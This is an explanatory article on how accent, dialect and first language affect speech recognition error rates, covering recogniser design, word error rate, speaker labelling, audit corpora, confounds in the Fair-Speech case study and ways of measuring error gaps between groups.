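# Accent and First-Language Information in Speech Recognition Models, and How Fairness Audits Use It

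## Speech recognisers, accents and error rates

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of speech into text by software called a speech recogniser. People use it in voice assistants, video subtitles, dictation and meeting notes. Speech recognisers have become very accurate on clear speech in major languages, but they still make more errors for some people than for others, and these differences often correlate with accent, first language, ethnicity or gender. A fairness audit systematically compares how well a system works for such groups of speakers.

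In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) point to healthcare, job interviews and court reporting as settings where a wrong transcript can do direct harm. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) had 207 online participants in the United States watch speakers with various accents give a talk, with either accurate or faulty subtitles. Faulty subtitles lowered the ratings of both the speaker and the talk, whoever was speaking. At equal subtitle quality, viewers did not penalise one accent group more than another, so the disadvantage probably arises because speakers whom the recogniser gets wrong more often receive worse ratings more often.

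### From sound to text

Suppose someone says "Please send the blue forms to my sister on Monday", which takes about three seconds. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a good model to follow this sentence through because *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) still describes it as the default open recogniser. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) sets out its design.

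Whisper receives sound as 16,000 measurements a second, or roughly 48,000 numbers for the sentence. A fixed calculation turns these into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The calculation uses 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds and measures 80 frequency bands in each, giving about 300 columns of 80 numbers. A vowel appears as strong energy at a few frequencies, and an "s" as energy spread across high frequencies. The spectrogram already reflects accent, because someone who says the vowel of "forms" differently produces strong energy at different frequencies.

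The encoder is the part of the recogniser that turns this picture into internal numbers. In Whisper, a small first stage halves the number of columns, leaving about 150 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. The positions then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the largest model. Each layer takes the list of numbers at every position (1,280 in that model) and outputs a new list of the same length. Each of these lists is called a representation. Training determines what each number in a list stands for; engineers don't choose it.

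The decoder turns the last layer's output into text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Whisper's decoder first outputs a marker for the language and another for the task (transcribing or translating), and then the words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the encoder's output and the text so far. If the sound after "the blue" is halfway between "forms" and "farms", the text so far can determine which word the decoder chooses. This tendency to produce likely text can also cause errors. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that Whisper outputs a sentence even for audio that contains no speech.

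### Encoder designs and ways of training

Most current encoders follow one of two designs. Whisper's is a Transformer, whose central operation is attention. For each position in the recording, a layer calculates how much weight to give every other position and combines their numbers using those weights, so the representation of "forms" can include information from "Monday" a second later. Attention has no built-in preference for nearby positions, even though much of what distinguishes one speech sound from another happens within a few hundredths of a second.

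Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Conformer*, added a convolution after attention to capture local patterns. A convolution is a small set of weights that slides along the recording and combines each position with those around it, so it responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. A Conformer layer runs a feed-forward step (which works on each position separately), then attention, then convolution, then a second feed-forward step. When the team stripped the design down piece by piece, removing the convolution raised the error rate from 4.5% to 4.9% on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. Removing it made almost no difference on the clean test set.

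Conformer-type and Whisper encoders are both widely used. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that included 86 systems in March 2026. Of the open systems, 28 had Conformer-type encoders and 25 had Whisper's. The best system on short English clips, Cohere Labs Transcribe, had a Conformer-type encoder and an average error rate of 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 encoders of the two kinds and found that accent and gender become easiest to extract at different depths in the two designs.

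The training method is a separate choice from the model's design. A self-supervised model starts with audio that has no transcripts. In the best-known method, *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), the training procedure hides about half of the time steps in a recording. For each hidden step, the model must pick the right sound unit from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones from the same recording. The researchers then add an output layer that maps each position to a letter, and fine-tune the model on transcribed speech. After pre-training on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audio, fine-tuning on just ten minutes of transcribed speech gave an error rate of 4.8% on clean audiobook readings, with help from a separate language model.

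Whisper skipped self-supervised pretraining. Its encoder and decoder learned together, from the start, to predict the transcripts of 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Radford and colleagues argued that self-supervised training produces a good encoder but no decoder of equal quality, and that a model fine-tuned on one dataset also learns that dataset's quirks. This difference matters for audits because a fine-tuned self-supervised model has two sets of training speakers, and a group may be missing from either.

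Training on large and varied web data has made Whisper robust to different accents only up to a point. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, credits the training data with this robustness, but in results published by Radford and colleagues, Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 7.0% on English speeches in the European Parliament and 18.6% on accented English from the same source.

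### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy. It compares the transcript with a reference, usually a careful human transcription, and counts the differences:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted (missing) words, I the number of inserted (extra) words, and N the number of words actually spoken. The scoring software first lines the two texts up in whichever way needs the fewest corrections. For the sentence about the forms, the result might look like this:

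| Spoken | please | send | the | blue | forms | to | my | sister | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | please | send | the | blue | farms | to | my | sister | (missing) | Monday |

If a speaker says ten words and the recogniser gets one wrong and misses another, the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.20, or 20%. If the recogniser had also inserted "morning" after "Monday", the rate would be 0.30.

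Because N counts only the spoken words, insertions can push WER above 100%. In *BlasBench* (2026), a test of Irish speech recognition, Whisper large-v3-turbo reached a WER of 587.6% on one dataset. Insertions accounted for 491.2 points of that, or nearly five inserted words for every word spoken.

Trivial differences in spelling and layout would dominate the error count if they weren't removed before scoring. Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um", and write all numbers in the same format. Radford and colleagues found that this kind of cleaning cut the measured error by up to half on several datasets, usually because the reference transcripts had quirks such as a space inside contractions. Two WER figures are therefore comparable only if the same cleaning was used for both.

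WER also treats all errors alike. In the example, losing "on" does no harm, while turning "forms" into "farms" might send somebody looking for the wrong thing, yet each adds 0.10 to the WER. Two systems can also have the same WER but make different kinds of errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, compares a version of Whisper with a rival on English spoken in a quiet room. They scored 8.3% and 8.2%, but Whisper missed more words and added fewer.

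Breaking errors down by type can help show where a recogniser's problems with accented speech arise. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that on 511 clips of Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 inserted extra words amounting to 9.62% of the words spoken, more than six times the rate of the smaller Whisper medium. About 43% of those insertions were repetition loops, in which the decoder outputs the same words over and over. The unfamiliar accent may have triggered these loops.

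The error gap between two groups is the difference between their word error rates, in percentage points. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap of 16 points. The rate for Black speakers was thus 84% higher than the rate for white speakers.

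### Accent, dialect, first language, ethnicity and gender

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that a group of people share. A dialect also includes grammar and vocabulary, as Markl and Lai (2023) explain in *Everyone has an accent*. In the interviews that Koenecke and colleagues used, one Black speaker said "he a pastor" where standard English has "he's a pastor". Leaving out the verb is a grammatical feature of African American Vernacular English, so it belongs to dialect and would remain if someone read the words aloud in another accent. *Multi-Accent Mandarin Dry-Vocal Singing Dataset* (2025) notes that speakers of different Chinese dialects sometimes cannot understand one another, whereas people who speak Mandarin with different regional accents usually can.

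Everyone has an accent, as Markl and Lai put it in the title of their paper. People who call English "unaccented" are usually describing an accent they do not notice.

A person's first language (L1) shapes their accent in languages they learn later. English distinguishes "v" from "w" and Hindi does not, so a Hindi speaker's "vest" and "west" may sound the same. An accent can be strong enough that software misidentifies the language being spoken. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) tests a language identifier on three collections of non-native English. The identifier labelled 93% of the clips as English in one collection, 57% in another and 14% in Svarah, a collection of Indian English. Most of the wrong labels were the speaker's first language or a related or neighbouring one, such as Catalan for Spanish-accented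 English.

A speaker's first language does not determine their accent. Two cousins might both grow up speaking Mandarin, but one moves to Glasgow at the age of five and ends up sounding like any other Glaswegian, while the other learns English at university in Chengdu from American recordings. A dataset that records first language gives both the same label, though a recogniser may handle their speech very differently. Accents also vary among native English speakers, such as Texans and Glaswegians. Markl and Lai note that second-language speakers with the same first language still vary widely, depending among other things on where, when and how they learned.

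Researchers often blur these categories. In *Speaking of accent*, Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) reviewed 22 papers on speech recognition and related technology and found that none defined accent. Ten grouped speakers by region or nationality, eight as native or non-native, four by first language and two by race, and some papers used more than one method. The choice changes who is grouped together. "Indian English", for example, covers people with dozens of first languages. Even Roll and colleagues, whose accent label is really first language, had to assign speakers who had reported only an accent to the nearest of six first languages.

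A speaker's ethnicity is a poor proxy for how they speak. Among the Black speakers studied by Koenecke and colleagues, the median error rates were 0.38 in Princeville, North Carolina, 0.31 in Washington, DC, and 0.20 in Rochester, New York. The Rochester rate was close to the 0.18 and 0.15 for the two places in California where the white speakers lived. The Rochester speakers also used the fewest features of African American Vernacular English, about a quarter as many per word as those in Princeville. A sample of 13 Rochester speakers is too small to show much about the city, but the pattern suggests that the systems had trouble with ways of speaking that some Black Americans use and others don't.

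Gender affects the voice mainly through pitch and resonance, which are not considered accent. Most speech datasets record gender as one of two values. Differences in error rate between men and women can still partly reflect dialect. Among the Black speakers, men had a higher error rate than women (0.41 against 0.30), but they also used more dialect features.

### Three questions

Testing whether a speech recogniser makes more errors for one group than for another requires recordings, reliable reference transcripts and a count of errors. It does not require access to the inside of the model, so Koenecke and colleagues could run this test on five companies' products.

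Researchers usually test whether a speaker's group can be read from a model's representations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a trait, such as first language, from those representations while the model itself stays unchanged. If a simple linear probe beats chance on speakers who were not in its training data, the trait is readable at the layer being probed.

People often assume, without noticing, that the information about accent or first language readable from a speech recogniser causes its extra errors for some speakers. In *Whose Voice Does the Model Hear?*, Swapnil Parekh describes recognisers turning the name Swapnil into "one pill" and attributes such disparities to the model's internal representations. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but showing that the information is readable and that the extra errors occur would not establish it. Roll and colleagues say that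 their probes measure how accessible a trait is and support no causal claim about how the model works.

A model can make more errors on some accents and also encode accent in a way a probe can detect, without one causing the other. Accent information may help transcription, just as recognising a Glasgow accent helps a listener work out which vowel the speaker meant, so an encoder that separates accents might transcribe them better than one that cannot. The errors may arise largely in the decoder, as with the repetition loops on Indian English. Or the gap may come from a shortage of training speech in an accent, which would leave the model bad at that accent's vowels whether or not a probe could identify the accent. Parekh, too, links the disparity to how well the training data covers each accent.

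To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to change or remove the accent information inside the model, transcribe the same recordings again, and see whether the errors for that group go down.

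## Choosing the speakers, labels and recordings for an audit

Before anyone looks inside a model for the cause of an error gap, they need to know the gap comes from the recogniser and not the recordings. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out that some studies find more errors for women than for men, others find fewer, and others find that the result depends on the subgroup. Most studies that compare several recognisers find the same groups at a disadvantage in all of them, so they attribute much of the disagreement to the auditors' methods.

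### Labelling the speakers

First language is the easiest label to collect, because most people can give theirs in one word. It leaves out when, where and how a speaker learned English, so the two Mandarin-speaking cousins described earlier would share a label even though they sound very different. The groups can also be small and include speakers from several countries. The Speech Accent Archive, a collection of accented English at George Mason University, sorts speakers by first language. Weinberger and Kelley's *Kiswahili* page there lists eleven people: six from Tanzania, four from Kenya and one from the Democratic Republic of Congo.

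An audit can also let speakers describe their own accents. Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings, offered contributors a fixed list of accents until mid-2022, then began letting them type in their own descriptions. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, examined 14,822 accent entries in the English data. After merging entries that meant the same thing, such as about ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States", they counted 164 distinct accents, only 16 of which came from the list. About two-thirds were places, from single cities to "European". Others described how strong the accent was, how educated it sounded, or just the voice, such as "sultry" or "sassy". Reid reports in *Common Voice and accent choice* that the pair also found their scheme for classifying accent descriptions useful for Kiswahili recordings.

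The accent descriptions that contributors type may be more accurate than any list, but an auditor can't easily use them to sort people into comparable groups. Only 17 contributors described their accent as Midwestern. Nobody checks the descriptions, and the list on the screen probably influences what people type.

Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues handle this better in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, which presents a set of recorded video calls. They asked participants to describe their accent and to say which languages they had learned before the age of five, when they started learning English and where they had lived for more than three years. A linguist then standardised the descriptions, changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English", for example, and working out a label from the person's history where somebody had written only "fluent". The public release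 keeps the original answers, so another auditor can group the speakers differently.

Region indicates accent only roughly. The standard code for Australian English covers both someone whose family has farmed in Queensland for generations and someone who grew up in Beirut and moved to Sydney. Reid and Williams warn that such codes hide the variation among migrants in particular. Ethnicity is often a worse indicator, as the low error rates for Black speakers in Rochester showed.

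It's also worth checking what a label means. Fair-Speech, a collection of voice commands that Meta released for fairness testing, has a category called "geographic variation". *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for three values of this category, and all three are income bands. An auditor who trusted the category's name would report a gap between richer and poorer speakers as a regional one.

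An audit that puts speakers into broad classes can miss groups with high error rates. The Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset sorts speakers into eight "dialects": six regions of the United States, one class for people whose first language is Spanish, and one for people whose first language is Asian. Herron and colleagues note that the "Asian" class mixes speakers from South and East Asia. A Tamil speaker's English may have little in common with a Japanese speaker's. If a recogniser had an error rate of 20% on one half of the class and 8% on the other, an auditor who saw only the 14% average might never learn about the higher rate.

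Merging groups makes sense when there is a reason to expect the recogniser to treat them alike. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) combines the six American regions in Sonos into one "Native" class. It also drops the oldest age class, which runs from 55 to 100 and so may include very different voices. The analysis keeps only speakers with the most common combinations of traits, which removes some confounds but excludes the other speakers.

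Measuring the accent itself is more precise. For *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, two trained phoneticians coded two answers from each speaker for the presence of 61 accent features, to measure how heavily the person used them. These scores can capture differences between speakers who share a label. However, the coding takes many hours of skilled listening, which limits how many speakers an audit can include.

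Most auditors will have to settle for labels. They should probably collect several (first language, age of learning English, places lived, the speaker's own description) and decide on the groups before seeing any error rates, because someone who regroups speakers afterwards can nearly always find a gap.

### Choosing a corpus

Most existing speech collections are unsuitable for an audit. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) considered 39 and used four. Some of the others lacked accent labels, some had no native speakers for comparison, some were too noisy, and some were still awaiting permission. The team also wanted recordings that the recognisers' developers hadn't used as benchmarks, since developers are more likely to notice problems on data they test on. By that rule, CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, is a poor choice for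 auditing Whisper because OpenAI used it as a benchmark. Training data is an even worse choice, which is a problem for Common Voice because developers also fine-tune recognisers on it.

The table compares eight collections that auditors can use for English.

| Corpus | Speakers | Groups | Type of speech | Speaker identifiers | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | About 3,000 | 392 first languages | Everyone reads the same short passage | One recording per speaker | Tiny groups for most languages; many different people made the recordings |
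| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | 6 first languages, 4 speakers each | Mostly read, some picture description | Yes | Students at one university |
| ALLSSTAR | 128 | 21 first languages, plus native English | Read and spontaneous | Yes | About 5 speakers per first language; students at one university |
| Common Voice (English) | Over 75,000 in 2021 | Accents from a list or self-described | Read | Yes | Accent optional and unchecked; mostly American |
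| Fair-Speech | 593 | Ethnicity, first language, age, gender, income | Unscripted voice commands | Sources conflict | Ethnicity overlaps with gender and first language |
| Sonos Voice Control | 1,038 | 8 dialect classes, age, gender | Voice commands | Yes | "Asian" class; ethnicity known for only a small share |
| Edinburgh corpus | At most 122 | 51 first languages, over 40 accents | Conversation between friends | Yes | Both speakers on one audio channel; few speakers per accent |
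| CORAAL | Dozens | African American speakers, by city | Interviews | Yes | No white speakers for comparison |

The Speech Accent Archive allows the cleanest comparison of pronunciation because every speaker reads the same 69 words, beginning "Please call Stella". The passage is so short that one mistake changes a speaker's error rate by 1.4 percentage points. It is also easy to find online, so a recogniser with a strong decoder may have learned to predict it. Metzger and colleagues had to remove stretches that annotators had marked as coughs, experimenters' comments and bird song. They kept only accents with at least 20 speakers, which left 12 varieties out of the 190 first languages in the carefully annotated part.

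L2-ARCTIC has far fewer people but about an hour of reading from each. That is useful for studying how somebody pronounces a sound across many words, but its four Hindi speakers, two men and two women from Iowa State University, can't represent Hindi speakers in general. Twenty-two of the speakers also described a series of pictures in their own words. No native English speaker had done this, so a member of Metzger's team recorded a description, and that one person is the American baseline for that part of their study.

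ALLSSTAR needs careful cleaning because some recordings don't match the text. Metzger and colleagues removed every clip on which all their recognisers had an error rate above 100%. This makes sense if the speaker read the wrong line, but it would also remove a clip in which someone read every word correctly and all the systems failed completely, which is the kind of failure a fairness audit is meant to find. It would be safer to have a person listen to the clips before any are removed.

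The Edinburgh corpus comes closest to everyday speech because it records friends chatting. When Sanabria and colleagues tested recognisers on it, they could calculate only one error rate per conversation, so they compared accents using conversations in which both people spoke the same variety of English. Later versions of the corpus have sentence-level timings. Whisper had an error rate of 19.7% on the test conversations, compared with 2.7% on clean audiobook readings. Some of that difference comes from accent and some from the switch to informal conversation, but the two figures don't show how much comes from each.

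An auditor needs speaker identifiers to average errors by person and to avoid putting the same voice in both the training and test data of a probe. Meta AI's *speech fairness dataset* page describes the participants in Fair-Speech as "de-identified with unique numbers", but Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, found no speaker identifiers in the release. They instead treated each unique combination of recorded traits as one speaker, which gave 146 "speakers" for 593 people. Auditors should check whether the copy they download has identifiers. They should also read the licence, since Veliche and colleagues say that the user agreement forbids building models that predict the speakers' labels, as a probe does.

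Combining several collections to get more speakers is difficult because their accent labels may not match. Reid and Williams found that none of the voice datasets they examined used a standard format for accents, so "Indian" may mean different things in different datasets.

### Recording quality, text and overlapping traits

Even after an auditor has chosen the groups and recordings, one group's higher error rate may come from something other than how its members speak.

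Background noise raises error rates, and some groups have noisier recordings than others. Herron and colleagues give low-income speakers in Fair-Speech as a likely example. Whether to remove the noise depends on what the audit is for. Auditors should keep it when testing whether a voice assistant works for people in crowded homes with old phones. To test whether the recogniser can handle those people's accent, auditors need to remove the noise or at least make it equal across groups.

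Having everyone read the same text isolates pronunciation, but it also removes dialect grammar and vocabulary, which may cause many of the errors. If people choose their own words, one group may happen to say harder things. Koenecke and colleagues dealt with this by calculating how predictable each group's sentences were to a language model. For Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues used broad prompts, such as asking people how they would search for a song, because people reading aloud pause in unnatural places and may mispronounce names they don't know.

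Groups that differ in several traits at once are the hardest to compare. The recordings that Metzger and colleagues used included a set of British and Irish accents in which all the Irish speakers were men. For the other accents, they took equal numbers of clips from men and women. Irish English had the most errors, on average 9 points more than southern English. If the recognisers also made more errors on men's speech, part of that gap would be due to gender. Koenecke and colleagues had a similar problem because CORAAL contains no white speakers. They took their white speakers from interviews recorded in California, so their Black and white speakers differed in region as well as race.

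### The Fair-Speech case study

Veliche and colleagues published error rates for Fair-Speech, broken down by one trait at a time. Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women. The rate was 7.5% for speakers aged 31 to 45 and 3.7% for those aged 46 to 65. Native English speakers had a higher rate (6.1%) than people with another first language (3.8%).

Herron and colleagues found all three patterns suspicious when they reproduced them. Voices change little in middle age, so there is no obvious reason for a recogniser to make twice as many errors for 40-year-olds as for 50-year-olds. The gender gap was much larger than in comparable studies, and in most other studies recognisers do worse on non-native speakers, not better. Veliche and colleagues had linked the gender gap to sociolinguistic work showing that women tend to speak in a more standard way. This may be true,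 but it doesn't explain the age gap. Because recognisers would be expected to perform similarly on two middle-aged groups, a gap between them suggests that something is wrong with the comparison.

The team ran three recognisers (Whisper medium and two fine-tuned self-supervised models) on the corpus. They removed noisy recordings, as well as speakers and clips with extreme error rates, since a few speakers averaged above 100%. The share of words missing from a standard English dictionary varied little between groups, so vocabulary was unlikely to explain differences in error rate. They then compared groups that differed in only one recorded trait, such as men and women who were all white native English speakers aged 31 to 45 on low incomes, and averaged the results across all such pairs. The overall age and gender gaps disappeared. Ethnicity was the only trait that still made a consistent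 difference, with more errors than average for Black speakers and fewer for white speakers.

The likely reason is that Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 9.5% for the 180 Black speakers in Fair-Speech, compared with about 4% for everyone else, and many more of the Black speakers' recordings come from men than from women. Any category that contains a lot of Black men will therefore have a higher error rate. Men, people aged 31 to 45 and native English speakers may all have high error rates partly because the three groups include many of the same people.

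The larger share of Black speakers among the men can't fully explain the gender gap. Suppose Whisper large-v2 had the same error rate for men and women of the same ethnicity, and every recording by a Black speaker came from a man. Men would then have an error rate of about 7.6% and women 4.0%. The real gap was slightly larger than that, even though the real imbalance was smaller. So either the recogniser did worse on Black men than on Black women, as Koenecke and colleagues found in their interviews, or a few men with extreme error rates pulled the average up. Herron and colleagues removed such speakers, which may be one reason their gap vanished. Matching on every trait also leaves few people in each group, which makes a small gap easy to miss. In some matched groups women had far more errors than men, and in others far fewer. The case study is good evidence that the published gender gap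 is misleading, but weaker evidence that gender makes no difference.

When Herron and colleagues separated native English speakers by ethnicity, only the Black speakers had more errors than the non-native groups, which was enough to make native speakers look worse as a whole. The corpus reveals little else about first language. All the native Mandarin speakers are Asian and almost all the native Spanish speakers are Hispanic, so no statistical method could separate the effect of language from that of ethnicity. Most other first languages have too few speakers; the team estimates that detecting even a ten-point gap takes about 35 people in each group.

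Dividing the speakers more finely can leave groups too small to give reliable results. Whisper did worst on a subgroup of Native Hawaiian speakers, although it did much better on Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders as a whole than on Black speakers. The subgroup has only 22 speakers in the corpus, so its result may reflect a few individuals.

### Real or synthetic voices

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by using software that imitates a voice from a short sample. The software can make voices with different accents say the same sentences, without background noise, as many times as needed. Herron and colleagues suggest this for future work, and cite earlier work in which artificially accented speech caused recognition errors similar to those caused by the speech of real non-native speakers.

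Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used the method to test three SpeechLLMs, which are language models that take in speech without a separate recogniser. They picked one man and one woman from the Edinburgh corpus for each of six accents (Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream American and southern British). A voice-cloning system then spoke 40 questions in each of the 12 voices, with and without hesitations, which produced 960 recordings and 2,880 answers across the three models.

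The team first asked the models to name the accent. They were right 19.4% of the time, while random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The models answered "mainstream American English" in 171 of 180 cases. They got all 30 American clips right but only five of the other 150. One model, Qwen3-Omni, identified the speaker's gender correctly in 98.3% of cases but the accent in only 25%.

They also asked the models to transcribe the recordings. Qwen3-Omni and OmniVinci had error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for every accent, and both did worst on southern British English. The third model, LFM2-Audio, ranged from 15.1% on British to 116.2% on Indian English, but it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, so its error rates are a poor measure of how well it recognises speech. Whisper small, which the team ran as a check, had error rates between 10.8% and 11.5% on all six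 accents.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues take the even results as a sign that recognition errors don't explain differences in how helpful the answers were, which is reasonable for the two accurate models. But the results would also be even if the cloning software had copied the voices and lost much of the accents. Sanabria and colleagues found that all the recognisers they tested, including Whisper, did considerably worse on real conversations in Indian English from the same corpus. Scripted questions are easier than conversation, so the comparison isn't exact, but 0.2 points is a surprisingly small amount for an Indian accent to add to a small recogniser's error rate.

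When another language model compared the answers in pairs, those given to Eastern European voices lost 192 comparisons and won 142, leaving out ties. Eighteen human raters also found the answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices less helpful than those to American voices. Answers to Eastern European women had the lowest average score, at 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for southern British women. However, each group had only one voice, so the score for Eastern European women is based on a single woman's voice. Collecting thousands of answers doesn't make up for this, and the team acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effect of accent from those of gender, the individual speaker and artefacts of the cloning.

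A cloned voice reads the auditor's sentences, so it lacks a dialect's grammar and word choice. It also lacks the variation of real speech, because people might speak faster with friends or have a stronger accent when tired. Cloning software learns from recordings, so it may be worst at imitating the accents that recognisers are worst at transcribing.

An auditor can check whether voice cloning has removed speakers' accents before trusting the results. Participants in the Edinburgh corpus also read the "Please call Stella" passage aloud. The auditor could generate the same passage in each person's cloned voice and run both versions through a recogniser. If the real readings show an error gap and the cloned ones don't, the cloning has probably removed the accents that the audit was supposed to test.

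## Measuring the error gap between groups

An auditor who has recordings, reference transcripts and group labels can calculate the error gap in four steps: put all the text in the same format, score each recording, average the scores for each speaker, and average the speakers' scores in each group. A careless choice at any step can create a gap or hide one.

### Putting the text in the same format

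Most researchers clean text with the normaliser that OpenAI released alongside Whisper. For English, it expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and converts number words to digits. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) lists correct transcripts that get high error rates after this normalisation. If the reference is "It's twelve twenty-five" and the recogniser outputs "It's 12:25", the normaliser turns the first into "it is 1225" and the second into "it is 12 25", which counts as two errors in three words. A correct transcript of "One hundred, two, one, one" gets an error rate of 400%.

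For other languages the normaliser doesn't convert numbers. On recordings from the Polish parliament, Whisper's error rate was 15.3% without number conversion and 13.3% with it. Conversion can also change which system looks better. Kacprzak and Fraś prompted a version of Whisper to write numbers as words. On Polish speeches in the European Parliament, this version had a lower error rate than ordinary Whisper before conversion (7.5% against 7.9%) but a higher one after it (7.2% against 7.0%).

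False errors from the way times and numbers are written can distort comparisons between systems, and they could also distort comparisons between groups of speakers. If one group mostly asks a voice assistant to set alarms and another mostly asks it for songs, the first group's error rate will include more of these false errors. Converting numbers to a consistent format before removing punctuation prevents some of them. Reading the worst-scoring transcripts from each group also helps, because a correct transcript with an error rate of 400% is easy to spot.

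### Averaging by speaker, then by group

Suppose a group has three speakers. One made 80 recordings, with an average error rate of 0.30. The other two made 10 recordings each, with an average of 0.10. Averaging all 100 recordings gives (80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.26, which mostly reflects the speaker who made 80 of them. Averaging the three speakers gives (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.167.

Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker first:

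group error rate = (1 / number of speakers) × (sum of the speakers' own average error rates)

Their reasons are that people contribute different amounts of speech and that recordings by the same person aren't independent. If a recogniser makes many errors on one recording of someone's voice, it will probably make many on the next. They note that the makers of the Sonos dataset prefer to average by recording because it's simpler.

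A similar problem arises in averaging error rates across one speaker's recordings. Suppose the recogniser gets the one-word recording "Stop" wrong and a 19-word sentence right. The average of the two error rates is 50%, but the recogniser got only one word in 20 wrong, which is 5%. Herron and colleagues average the recordings' error rates. When recordings vary a lot in length, dividing each person's total errors by their total words is probably safer.

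The choice between weighting error rates by speaker and by recording doesn't always matter. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tests recognisers on people whose speech is affected by weak or poorly controlled muscles. GPT-4o's error rate was 60.7% when weighted by speaker and 60.1% when weighted by recording. But an auditor has to calculate both to know whether the choice matters, and a large difference between them is a sign that a few people dominate the data.

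Averaging by speaker also can't make up for having too few speakers. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), which has only six test speakers, recalculates its result with each speaker left out in turn, a check that any audit could copy. In the example above, leaving out the first speaker gives 0.10, and leaving out either of the others gives 0.20.

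Herron and colleagues removed extreme speakers from Fair-Speech by dropping anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe a typical member of the group, but if the recogniser fails completely for one Tamil speaker in 20, an audit should report it. The rule also can't remove anyone from a group of ten or fewer, because nobody in a group that small can be more than three standard deviations from the group's mean.

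### Absolute gap, relative gap, ratio and worst group

If a recogniser has an error rate of 3% for one group and 6% for another, the error gap is three percentage points, or 100% in relative terms, and the ratio of worst to best is 2. If the rates are 40% and 43%, the gap is still three points, but only 7.5% in relative terms.

These measures can move in opposite directions. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) connected Whisper large-v2's encoder to a language model that writes the transcript. They then removed encoder layers from the top, two at a time, and retrained the connecting part each time. The table gives the system's error rates on Fair-Speech for all speakers and for the two groups they tracked, along with the gap measures.

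| | Full encoder | 2 layers removed | 8 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |
| Black speakers (worst group) | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| Asian speakers | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| Absolute gap | 13.5 points | 15.0 points | 24.5 points |
| Relative gap | 99% | 115% | 92% |
| Ratio | 1.99 | 2.15 | 1.92 |

Removing eight layers multiplied each group's error rate by about 1.9, so the absolute gap between the groups nearly doubled while the ratio fell only slightly. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the damaged system was a little fairer, although it now got half of Black speakers' words wrong.

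*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports a more extreme case. Blanking out 30% of the audio in Fair-Speech lowered the ratio between the error rates of the worst and best ethnic groups for all nine recognisers tested, because every group's error rate became very high. A low ratio can also come from a poor recogniser. One based on wav2vec 2.0 had the lowest ratio on undamaged audio, 1.58, but got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a higher ratio, 3.03, but its error rate for Black speakers was only 8.5%.

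Ratios are also unstable when the best group's error rate is close to zero. The same team found that Whisper small's error rate was about 1% for speakers whose first language was Filipino and 14% for those whose first language was French, a ratio of 15. They included any language with at least 50 recordings, but Fair-Speech has about 45 recordings per person, so a group could be only one or two people.

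"Relative gap" has more than one meaning. Herron and colleagues measure each group against the dataset average, then subtract the lowest result from the highest. For the full encoder in the table, this gives a gap of 63%, compared with 99% when the better-served group is the baseline. The average also depends on which speakers are in the dataset. Black speakers made 30% of the recordings, which raises the overall error rate to 21.6%, compared with 19.9% when the seven ethnic groups are weighted equally. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports an equally weighted average, along with the absolute gap between the best and worst accent groups.

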